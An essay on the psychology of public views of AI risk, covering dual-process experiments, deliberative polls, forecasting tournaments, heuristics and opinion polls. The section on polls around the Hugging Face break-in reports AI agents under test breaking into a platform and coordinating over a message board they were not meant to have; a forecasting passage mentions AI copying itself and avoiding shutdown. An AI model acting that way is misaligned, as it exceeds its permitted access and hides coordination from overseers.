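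Another challenge comes from experiments in which people answer the same problem twice. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven such studies of the bat-and-ball problem. Participants first answered against a deadline while holding other material in memory, which left them little capacity for deliberation. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. Many of those who ended up with the correct answer, 5 cents, had also given it the first time, whereas the usual account predicts that they would have begun with 10 cents and corrected it.

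Most participants were wrong both times, so the studies do not show that intuition is generally reliable. Other researchers doubt that most correct answers come from intuition, and a deadline may not rule out all deliberate thought. But Bago and De Neys showed that people can be right without first overcoming a wrong intuition. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys proposes that several intuitions arise at once, with different strengths. People answer with the strongest if it is well ahead of the rest, but when two are about equally strong, they feel uncertain and start deliberating as a result.

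De Neys's model fits views of AI fairly well. Someone may have both the intuition that computers do what people tell them to and the intuition that building something cleverer than oneself is dangerous. Whether that person stops to think would depend on how similar the two intuitions are in strength, and deliberation could then favour either one.

### What slow thinking should do to views of AI

If people neglect AI risk because their first intuition is that it isn't serious, those who tend to check their intuitions should worry more than those who don't, and giving people extra time to think should make them worry more. If the intuitive reaction is alarm, perhaps because of films, both predictions reverse. Deliberation might also push people further in whichever direction they already lean, as it can when they use their reasoning to defend their group. Reflective people would then have more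 extreme views, but their average level of worry could be the same as everyone else's.

The polls are some evidence against the idea that people intuitively neglect AI risk. People answer pollsters within seconds, and most say they are concerned about AI and human survival. If quick answers reveal intuitions, the intuitive response to that question is worry. AI is nearly absent from answers to open questions, but dual-process theory explains less about that, because it describes what people do with an answer that has already come to mind.

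A two-response experiment could test the predictions. Participants would rate the danger from AI under a deadline while remembering a string of digits, then rate it again after several minutes of thought. Half would do the same for a risk such as a pandemic, to check whether deliberation affects ratings of AI differently or just moves people towards the middle of any scale. Psychologists do not appear to have run this experiment. Like other experiments on AI catastrophe, it could show that people's estimates had changed but not that they had become more accurate.

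Worry can lead people to think harder, according to research reviewed in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025). A bad mood can signal that something is wrong and lead people to examine evidence more closely. If so, alarmed people may be more reflective because their alarm made them think. A survey that measured alarm and reflection at the same time could not show which had caused the other.

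### Are reflective people more worried?

Few studies have examined whether deliberation changes views of AI, and none was designed to find out whether reflective people think an AI catastrophe more likely. The closest result that supports this idea concerns extinction in general. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment based on a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared a world with no catastrophe (A), a catastrophe that kills most people (B) and one that kills everyone (C), and said whether the difference between A and B or between B and C was greater. Those with higher cognitive reflection scores were more likely to choose the difference between B and C, which means they saw extinction as especially bad for reasons beyond the number of deaths.

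The researchers suggested that deliberate thinking may lead people to find extinction uniquely bad. Education or ability with numbers could also explain the result, since both tend to go with high scores. The result also concerns how bad extinction would be, not how likely AI is to cause it. A reflective person could think extinction the worst thing that could happen and still consider AI very unlikely to cause it.

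Studies that ask about AI itself lean slightly the other way. In samples from the United Kingdom and Arab countries, *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025) found that people with a higher need for cognition were more accepting of AI, though personality mattered less than the researchers had expected. A paper on attitudes to ChatGPT, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, cites earlier findings on need for closure, the wish for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People who scored high on it had more negative attitudes to AI. (Confusingly, researchers abbreviate both need for closure and need for cognition to NFC, although the two are close to opposites.)

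These findings suggest that people who like to think are a little more comfortable with AI, as one would expect if unease about it were intuitive. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because people can accept AI and still fear it. Someone may use a chatbot at work every day and think that a much more capable successor could kill everyone, as a number of AI researchers do. People who enjoy thinking may also be more comfortable with AI because they try new technology sooner and get used to it.

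Two further projects collected much of the data needed for a better test. Lau and colleagues ran six studies with 1,341 participants to develop a questionnaire on how critically people use AI, and also measured cognitive reflection, need for cognition and fear of AI. They mainly wanted to know whether people check what chatbots tell them. High scorers on the questionnaire were better at spotting false statements from a chatbot, but this has no bearing on whether AI will escape control. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey of 1,850 people that measured need for cognition and also asked about several dangers. The average agreement that unchecked AI development could pose an existential threat was 4.91 on a seven-point scale, higher than the 4.16 for widespread job losses. The survey was designed to explain how people feel about AI running public discussions, so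 it treated need for cognition and perceived risk as possible explanations of those feelings. A sample of 1,850 gives a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.07 between the two.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Learning the arguments may make experts worry, but experts who were already worried may also have sought the arguments out, and sceptics may have looked into AI safety briefly, thought it was mistaken and seen no reason to learn its vocabulary. Experts who haven't heard of a concept also don't necessarily deliberate less, since they may have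 thought very hard about other parts of AI.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' panels

Most experiments on slow thinking last a few minutes, but deliberative polls give people hours or days. James Fishkin, a political scientist who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants a briefing with arguments for and against several proposals, and bring them together in small groups. The groups question experts who disagree, and the participants then retake the survey. In the better designs, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating, so organisers can subtract any change due to the news or to answering the same questions twice.

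One deliberative poll, which had a control group, concerned the use of AI in government decisions about resettling refugees, welfare-to-work programmes and parole. Participants became more supportive of AI in such decisions after learning about the three uses, according to *Science and Technology*, a collection of summaries from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). The centre also reports on a forum about chatbots that the lab ran with the technology company Meta. It involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, in 166 small groups, with a control group in each country. Participants came away with a more positive view of AI's impact, especially those who had known little about AI.

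In both of these polls, thinking slowly about AI made people like it more, which is some evidence against the idea that the public would be alarmed if it thought more carefully. But the polls were about uses of AI in the near future, so a participant could leave happier about chatbots and no less afraid of losing control over later AI systems. The ten questions at the Meta forum, for example, included which sources chatbots should draw on and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers these opinions country by country.

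In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national deliberation on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make decisions about people, for example in housing or health care, but not generative AI such as chatbots. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants and 273 controls across the country, and another 52 participants and 67 controls in Colorado. Groups of this size can reveal only fairly large effects. If about half of each national group supported a proposal after the event, a difference of up to nine percentage points between them could easily be due to chance. In Colorado the margin would be about 18 points. Surveying everyone before and after the event and comparing each person's answers makes the estimate more precise.

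In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the discussions, they were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. This suggests that deliberation can turn general unease about AI into specific conditions for its use.

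Sponsors can influence such a result without anyone arguing dishonestly. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies helped organise the forum on agents. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance, but the guiding questions had already set the subject. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, these were how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. Spending a day on such questions will naturally lead people to think of good uses for agents. A forum on whether companies should build more autonomous agents at all might have shifted the same people's views in the opposite direction.

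Small choices of words in a briefing can also affect people's views. The Program for Public Consultation (2024), a research group at the University of Maryland, told survey respondents that AI may add several trillion dollars to the world economy. It then described dangers such as criminals using AI to attack energy grids or take control of weapons, and introduced some of these concerns as "long-term or hypothetical". That description is accurate, but the economic growth was also a forecast, and the briefing attributed it to experts. To find out how much this matters, organisers could give half of their participants a briefing that calls the growth "long-term or hypothetical" and attributes the dangers to experts. Without this comparison, a control group can show that the event changed people's minds but not which part of it did.

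An AI-assisted platform moderated the video discussions in the Stanford forums, so participants spent hours using AI software that, judging by their high ratings of the event, worked well. The controls had no such experience, so some of the participants' more positive attitude to AI may come from using the software rather than from the arguments. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out that much of the evidence that deliberation improves judgement comes from meetings in person. Those findings may not fully apply to video calls.

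People in a group also influence one another. At a workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan in December 2024, the organisers measured opinions before and after the discussion and displayed the changes. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the average opinion of one statement went from −0.17 (slight disagreement) to 0.69 (clear agreement). The participants may have found good reasons to agree or gone along with the others. Asking them again in private a month later would help show which.

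Citizens' panels provide less evidence about whether deliberation changes minds, because their main product is usually a set of recommendations. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI. Recommendations from such a panel show what a group of ordinary people can agree on after deliberating, but not what the same people would have recommended at the start.

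Random selection doesn't remove self-selection entirely, since people can decline the invitation. Those who agree to spend a weekend talking about AI are probably more interested in it than those who refuse. A control group recruited in the same way makes the comparison fair, but the result still applies only to people willing to attend. This seriously limits how well deliberation can predict the wider public's reaction to more information about AI, because many people would never read it.

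### A talk on extinction at Harvard

One recent event did deal with extinction. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering the physicist Greg Kestin's questions and counterarguments, such as whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 people said before and after the event about the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded.

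The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds like more than it was. Respondents chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians are the midpoints of those two. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The change depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject:

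| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who became less worried were only two people, so their change may well be due to chance. The pattern among the others is clearer, but two explanations fit it equally well. People who haven't thought much about AI catastrophe may become more worried when they do, or people may adopt some of what a fluent speaker tells them, particularly if they have no arguments of their own. Newcomers at the Meta forum shifted towards a more positive view of AI, and newcomers at Harvard towards a more negative one. These results don't contradict each other, because the two events asked different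 questions, but at both events newcomers moved towards the view of AI that the event favoured.

Attendees' confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among those who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that attendees had really updated their beliefs. But a well-presented argument can make people more confident whether or not it is sound. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous.

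The audience was far from typical. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who answered a similar question about extinction in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though they weren't told to assume unimpeded development. Agreement among attendees also had little room to grow, and rose only to 96%. Nobody recorded whether attendees later gave money or wrote to a legislator, so we can't tell from the event whether changing people's minds about AI changes what they do.

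There was no control group either. A fairer test would be to invite people to a science talk without telling them the topic, then randomly assign them to hear Soares, an equally good sceptic, or a lecture on something else. If both AI talks raised worry, the cause would probably be thinking about the subject. If each talk moved its audience towards the speaker's view, the cause would be persuasion.

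### Forecasters who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the longest and most demanding tests, with people chosen for their expertise or their record of accurate forecasting. Its 2022 tournament involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. They forecast alone, then in teams with their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written. They considered extinction and also an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. The two groups were nearly as far apart on this as on extinction.

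Months of debate moved neither group very far. If only one group had been relying on unexamined intuition, the debate should have exposed this and moved that group towards the other. Both may have thought carefully about AI before they arrived, or both may have used the extra time to improve their case. The debate was also limited because the tournament covered many subjects and participants could not give AI their full attention.

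In 2023 the institute tried again with AI as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project with 22 people, 11 worried and 11 sceptical, whom the institute chose because they disagreed. The worried participants were all experts on AI or existential risk, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, talked, and searched together for cruxes, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their minds about the danger. The median estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 moved like this:

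| Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried participants lowered their estimate from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each group changed its estimate by about a fifth, and the worried estimate fell from 250 times the sceptical one to about 167 times. The groups still disagreed, whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by about one percentage point.

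The institute found little evidence that the two sides disagreed because they had misunderstood each other or not tried hard enough. Both expected much the same from AI in the next few years, but they disagreed about the longer term and about how readily the world as a whole changes. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a collapse in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried participants gave 40%. The sceptics had not dismissed the danger on instinct, but thought that it would take much longer to arrive and that humanity would have time to respond.

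With 22 people, the medians are imprecise, and there was no control group. The institute also picked people with firm and opposite views, who are probably the hardest to persuade. The Harvard newcomers may never have heard the arguments before, whereas most of the forecasters knew them well. Deliberation may change views mainly when it brings new information, and do little when people already know the arguments. If that is right, members of the public who know least about AI could change their minds most, and what they hear first will strongly influence the views they settle on.

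In 2025, the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate across all subjects, but both had underestimated AI progress. Before the tournament ended in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Across four questions on AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

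These misses are evidence against the idea that careful people given plenty of time will judge AI correctly. They also give some reason to think the sceptics' timelines were too slow. The sceptics relied partly on having time to respond, so this should probably raise their estimates of the danger somewhat. It is unclear by how much, because a system can win mathematics medals without being out of control. The institute found that forecasters who had been more accurate on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

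## Judging AI by vivid examples and feelings

The forecasters who spent months on AI risk could study statistics and test their arguments on opponents. People who give an opinion on AI in a few seconds are more likely to rely on the examples that come to mind, or on whether they like the technology. Psychologists call these shortcuts the availability heuristic and the affect heuristic. Either one can make a danger seem bigger or smaller than it is. People's examples and feelings about AI can come from many sources, including killer robots in films, useful chatbots and, since July 2026, a real break-in by AI agents.

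### Ease of recall and liking

People use the availability heuristic when they judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman introduced it in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names and then said whether it contained more men or more women. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants, asked to recall the names, remembered about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others.

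The heuristic usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable, such as fame or heavy news coverage. That is probably why participants in the 1978 study of causes of death thought homicide killed more people than diabetes.

People's judgments can depend more on how easily examples come to mind than on how many they recall. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled 12 rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had struggled to find the last few. Researchers could use the same design for AI by asking one group to list two ways AI could cause a catastrophe and another group to list ten. If people rely on ease of recall, the group that lists ten should think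 a catastrophe less likely.

People using the affect heuristic judge risk by affect, the quick feeling of good or bad that something evokes, rather than by what they remember. People who like a technology tend to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who dislike it do the opposite. Vivid memories often come with strong feelings, so the affect heuristic can be hard to distinguish from the availability heuristic, but the two sometimes predict different judgements. For example, a programmer who loves AI coding tools may remember dozens of their mistakes. The availability heuristic predicts that this programmer will consider the tools risky, while the affect heuristic predicts that the programmer will consider them safe.

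### Why people treat risk and benefit as opposites

People who rate a technology as riskier usually rate it as less beneficial. Among technologies in wide use, the riskier ones should if anything be more beneficial, because dangerous technologies that do little good tend not to last. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that people judge both risk and benefit from a single feeling, and tested this in two experiments.

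In the first study, students rated the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies, with some students working against a deadline. People in a hurry have less time to consider risk and benefit separately, so they should rely more on their feelings. As predicted, the negative correlation between risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure. Careless answers can't easily explain this, because random errors make correlations weaker.

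In the second, participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, and then read about either risks or benefits, but not both. Those who read that nuclear power had large benefits, for instance, tended to lower their ratings of its risk, although they had learned nothing new about risk. Those who read that its risk was low tended to see larger benefits. Efendić and colleagues reproduced the experiment with a larger sample in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021). The experiment shows that information about benefits affects judgements of risk, but feelings may not be the only reason. A reader might infer that an industry able to supply so much electricity must be competent, and therefore safe.

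Assuming that a more useful technology is less risky would be a serious error in judging whether people could lose control of AI. An AI system that can run a laboratory by itself is more useful than one that can't, and also more dangerous if it pursues the wrong goal. But if people judge AI by how they feel about it, news of a drug discovered with AI could make loss of control seem less likely, and news of a chatbot scandal could make them doubt the drug. Finucane's experiments did not include AI, but repeating the second one with AI would be cheap.

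The closest evidence on AI is a survey. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. They later published the work in the journal AI & Society as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as "AI promotes innovation" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The averages, on a scale from −100 to +100, were:

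| Rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risky | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Useful | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Good overall | −19.7 | −4.0 |

Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with only about −0.3 among the experts. The affect heuristic would produce this pattern if the experts knew enough to judge risk and benefit separately. Ratings of risk and benefit also accounted for 82% of the variation in the public's overall verdicts on AI, compared with 55% for the experts. Many members of the public may have been giving much the same answer whether they were asked about risk, benefit or their overall view.

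Some of the correlation comes from the study's design, because a participant who happened to get several grim scenarios would have good reason to report high risk and low benefit. But the experts got their scenarios in the same way, so the design cannot easily explain why the correlation was about twice as strong among the public.

The experts' lower ratings of risk do not show that the public is wrong. Brauner and colleagues recruited experts through their own networks and publicly listed email addresses, and accepted anyone with basic knowledge of AI and more than a year in the field. Only 57 of the 119 called themselves experts or recognised authorities. The experts were also younger than the public sample and mostly male. People who like AI are presumably more likely to make a career of it, so feelings could lower experts' estimates of risk too.

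The two groups agreed fairly well about which scenarios were likely (a correlation of 0.73). However, the public gave higher likelihood ratings than the experts to AI destroying humanity and escaping human control. The experts gave higher ratings to AI improving people's health and favouring certain groups. If the experts are right, the public is overestimating the most extreme dangers and underestimating the risk of discrimination.

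### Dread, the unknown and nuclear power

The German survey borrowed its approach from psychometric research on risk, which began in the 1970s to find out why people fear some technologies more than others. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people in Oregon, most of them members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group. They rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. They also rated each risk on nine qualities, such as whether people take it voluntarily, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly.

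Many of these qualities go together. For example, people often dread risks that can kill large numbers of people at once. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying scores that can account for such overlaps. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic used it to place 81 hazards on two main dimensions. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, involuntary and unfair in who bears the risk. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions.

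Slovic also compared how different groups ranked the original 30 activities and technologies, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | College students | Risk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year. The lay groups estimated that nuclear power kills the fewest people of all 30 hazards in an ordinary year, but some expected more than 100,000 deaths in a disastrous one. So they disagreed with the experts partly about how bad an accident could be and partly about how much a rare disaster should count. There were only 15 experts, and they specialised in assessing risk in general, not in reactors.

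Few researchers have rated AI on Slovic's full set of qualities, and Brauner and colleagues used only broad ratings of risk and benefit. Loss of control over AI would probably score high on both dread and unknown risk, because it could kill everyone, most people have no say in it, and experts disagree about how it might happen. A system that recommends music would score low on dread. "AI" is too broad to have a single position on these dimensions, so a study would have to ask about particular uses or outcomes.

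If people fear AI because it is unfamiliar, regular users should worry less. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. Research cited by Brauner and colleagues is mixed. One study found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, while another found that computer science students saw less risk than the general public. People may become familiar with chatbots by using them without learning much about what later systems will do.

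Nuclear power is a poor guide to AI in one important way, because Slovic's experts could judge its risk from a record of past deaths. By that standard, a hazard that has killed few people is small, so AI would rank low on annual deaths today even if it were likely to cause a catastrophe in ten years. AI experts who worry about extinction are not relying on past deaths either, so if they and the public disagree, it is not necessarily because the experts use statistics and the public uses feelings.

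### What comes to mind as a cause of extinction

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. There was no list to choose from. In a 2023 YouGov poll, people had picked up to three causes from a list, which allows a rough comparison:

| Cause | Named without prompting (Rethink Priorities, 2024) | Chosen from a list (YouGov, 2023) |
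|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or similar weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

People named AI about half as often in the 2024 survey, which gave no list, as they chose it from the list in the YouGov poll. They named climate change, pandemics and asteroids more often without a list, partly because nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while people in the YouGov poll picked about two on average. AI's lower share in the 2024 survey is more striking because people gave more answers there.

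Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. AI may not occur to people as a cause of extinction, though they find it plausible once they see it. Or they may think of it but worry that it will sound silly, and feel freer to choose it when a pollster lists it. Only the first is an effect of availability. An anonymous survey could test the second by telling half of the respondents that some scientists take the danger seriously, without naming AI in the question. More general reassurance, such as saying that no answer is too unusual, should lead more people to mention AI if they had thought of it but were holding back.

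Availability does not easily explain the rest of the list. Covid-19 had recently made pandemics easy to imagine, but 25% of people named cosmic events, though nobody alive has seen an asteroid cause an extinction. People have seen asteroids in films and learned about the dinosaurs, but they have also seen murderous robots in films, and only 9% named AI. Naming a cause also doesn't show how likely someone thinks it is. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, while the most common answer was around 1%.

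Limiting people to three answers also means that naming one risk leaves less room for others. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, seemed the most likely to name AI, even though the party's manifesto did not raise concerns about it. They were also much less likely to name climate change, which left them an answer to use for something else. Because of the same limit, a new pandemic could push AI off people's lists without changing what anyone thinks about AI.

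### Polls before and after the Hugging Face break-in

Some people who work on AI safety have expected the public to take AI risk more seriously after a dramatic incident, and availability gives a reason to expect this. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days through a message board they were not supposed to have. METR evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

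Quinnipiac polled Americans before and after the break-in. In March 2026, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since the previous April, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, about two months after OpenAI announced the break-in, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 53%. If the two samples were about the same size, chance alone could produce a four-point difference. The polls are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two, which rules out a large lasting increase on this question.

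The question is not ideal, though, because it asks about daily life. Someone could become much more afraid of AI agents escaping control and still expect AI to be helpful at work. Opinion could also have shifted in August and shifted back by late September. Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem covers part of that period, and very few people named technology in August or September.

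Other polls are harder to line up with the incident:

- In late June, a few weeks before it, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The figure was 37% in 2021, and among people aged 30 and over most of the rise came in the first two years. The same question asked again in August would have made a good comparison.
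- Rutgers reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Much of that rise may have come before the break-in.
- Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, Gallup (2026) found, with a larger fall among adults under 30. A comparison across a whole year can't separate one event from everything else that happened.

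YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) points towards a rise in concern. It covers a poll from 18 to 21 September that asked how serious the risks of AI are, and the break-in might affect answers to that question more than answers to one about daily life. But a rise by September could have other causes. Huo's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported that a resignation at the AI company Anthropic was attracting public attention at the same time as the break-in.

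After reports of such incidents, YouGov found that 56% of Britons held the company that built and deployed the system most responsible. It also found that 61% wanted stricter government regulation of how companies test AI, while only 24% favoured industry self-regulation. YouGov had no earlier answers to the same questions, and many Britons may have held these views before they heard about any break-in.

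The evidence so far suggests that the incident had little effect on how Americans expect AI to affect their own lives, but it doesn't show whether the incident made them more afraid of losing control of AI. Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from another poll. They could take respondents who had not heard of the break-in, describe it to a random half, ask everyone about several AI risks, and ask again a month later. The Zurich headline experiments suggest that fear of catastrophe would rise at first, but they cannot show for how long.

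### The 2025 suicide reports and two nuclear accidents

In late August 2025, newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had had long conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that online searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, rose along with the coverage. No comparable rise had followed earlier warnings, such as an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a statement by experts on the risk of extinction, and an international summit at Bletchley Park in England.

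Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to availability and partly to the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, whereas an AI takeover resembles nothing they have experienced. This explanation is plausible, but the search data don't establish it. Raine's parents also sued OpenAI, and officials were discussing new rules for chatbots, so some people may have searched for regulation because it was in the news. Search tools usually show interest relative to its peak, so "close to zero" can still be a large number of searches. Trippenbach and colleagues are also campaigners who want AI safety groups to talk more about everyday harms, and the rise supports their strategy.

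A search is a small act of engagement that may not lead to anything else. A year after the reports, hardly any Americans told Gallup that technology was the country's most important problem. But Quinnipiac's harm figure rose by 11 points over a twelve-month period that included the reports. The reports may have contributed, along with worries about jobs and people's own experience of AI.

A single nuclear accident can have a lasting effect on public opinion. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died and little radiation escaped, but well over 100,000 people left the area. *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (Rosa and Dunlap, 1994) traces American polls before and after the accident. Support for new plants fell sharply, then partly recovered, but by the early 1980s most Americans opposed them. Opposition grew again after the explosion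 at Chernobyl in 1986, which killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spread radioactive material across Europe.

Even here, the accidents explain only part of the change. Support was already falling before Three Mile Island, and American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then, largely because of cost. The volunteers in Oregon had ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards before either accident. Dread can evidently build up without a famous disaster in the industry itself, and in this case it may have done so because people associated reactors with nuclear bombs.

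The Hugging Face break-in injured no one, happened on computers and left no pictures of an evacuation, so it may not have been vivid enough. But if researchers decide how vivid an event was after seeing the polls, no result could count against availability. In a fair test, people would rate the vividness of several incidents from written descriptions, and researchers would then check whether the more vivid ones led to bigger changes in concern.

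An increase in concern would not necessarily be a bias either. Slovic pointed out that an accident can act as a signal. The public may learn little about trains from a crash that kills many people, while a harmless accident in a poorly understood technology may reveal that the whole system is less safe than its operators believed. Someone who hadn't known that AI agents could coordinate an attack learned something in July 2026. Availability would be the better explanation if people reacted less to a dull report of the same facts, or if their concern faded with the memory even though the systems were no safer.

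### Overreaction and the case for dread

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong feelings can make people ignore how unlikely a danger is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein drew on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which people said how much they would pay to avoid something unpleasant. The median amounts were:

| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
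|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the risk was 99 times as high, people paid 18 times as much to avoid losing money, but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid an electric shock. The prospect of a shock seems to have bothered them almost regardless of how likely it was.

If people respond to the prospect of AI catastrophe as they do to the prospect of an electric shock, they might want much the same precautions whether the chance was 1 in 6 or 1 in 10,000, the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range. They would overreact if the true figure was near the low end, for example by supporting a ban that delayed valuable medicines. People who feel nothing at the thought of AI catastrophe might ignore the risk at either probability. To measure this, researchers could give different groups different probabilities and ask how long a delay in AI development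 they would accept. The longest delay offered would have to be long enough that people didn't all choose it, since many might think even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is too high.

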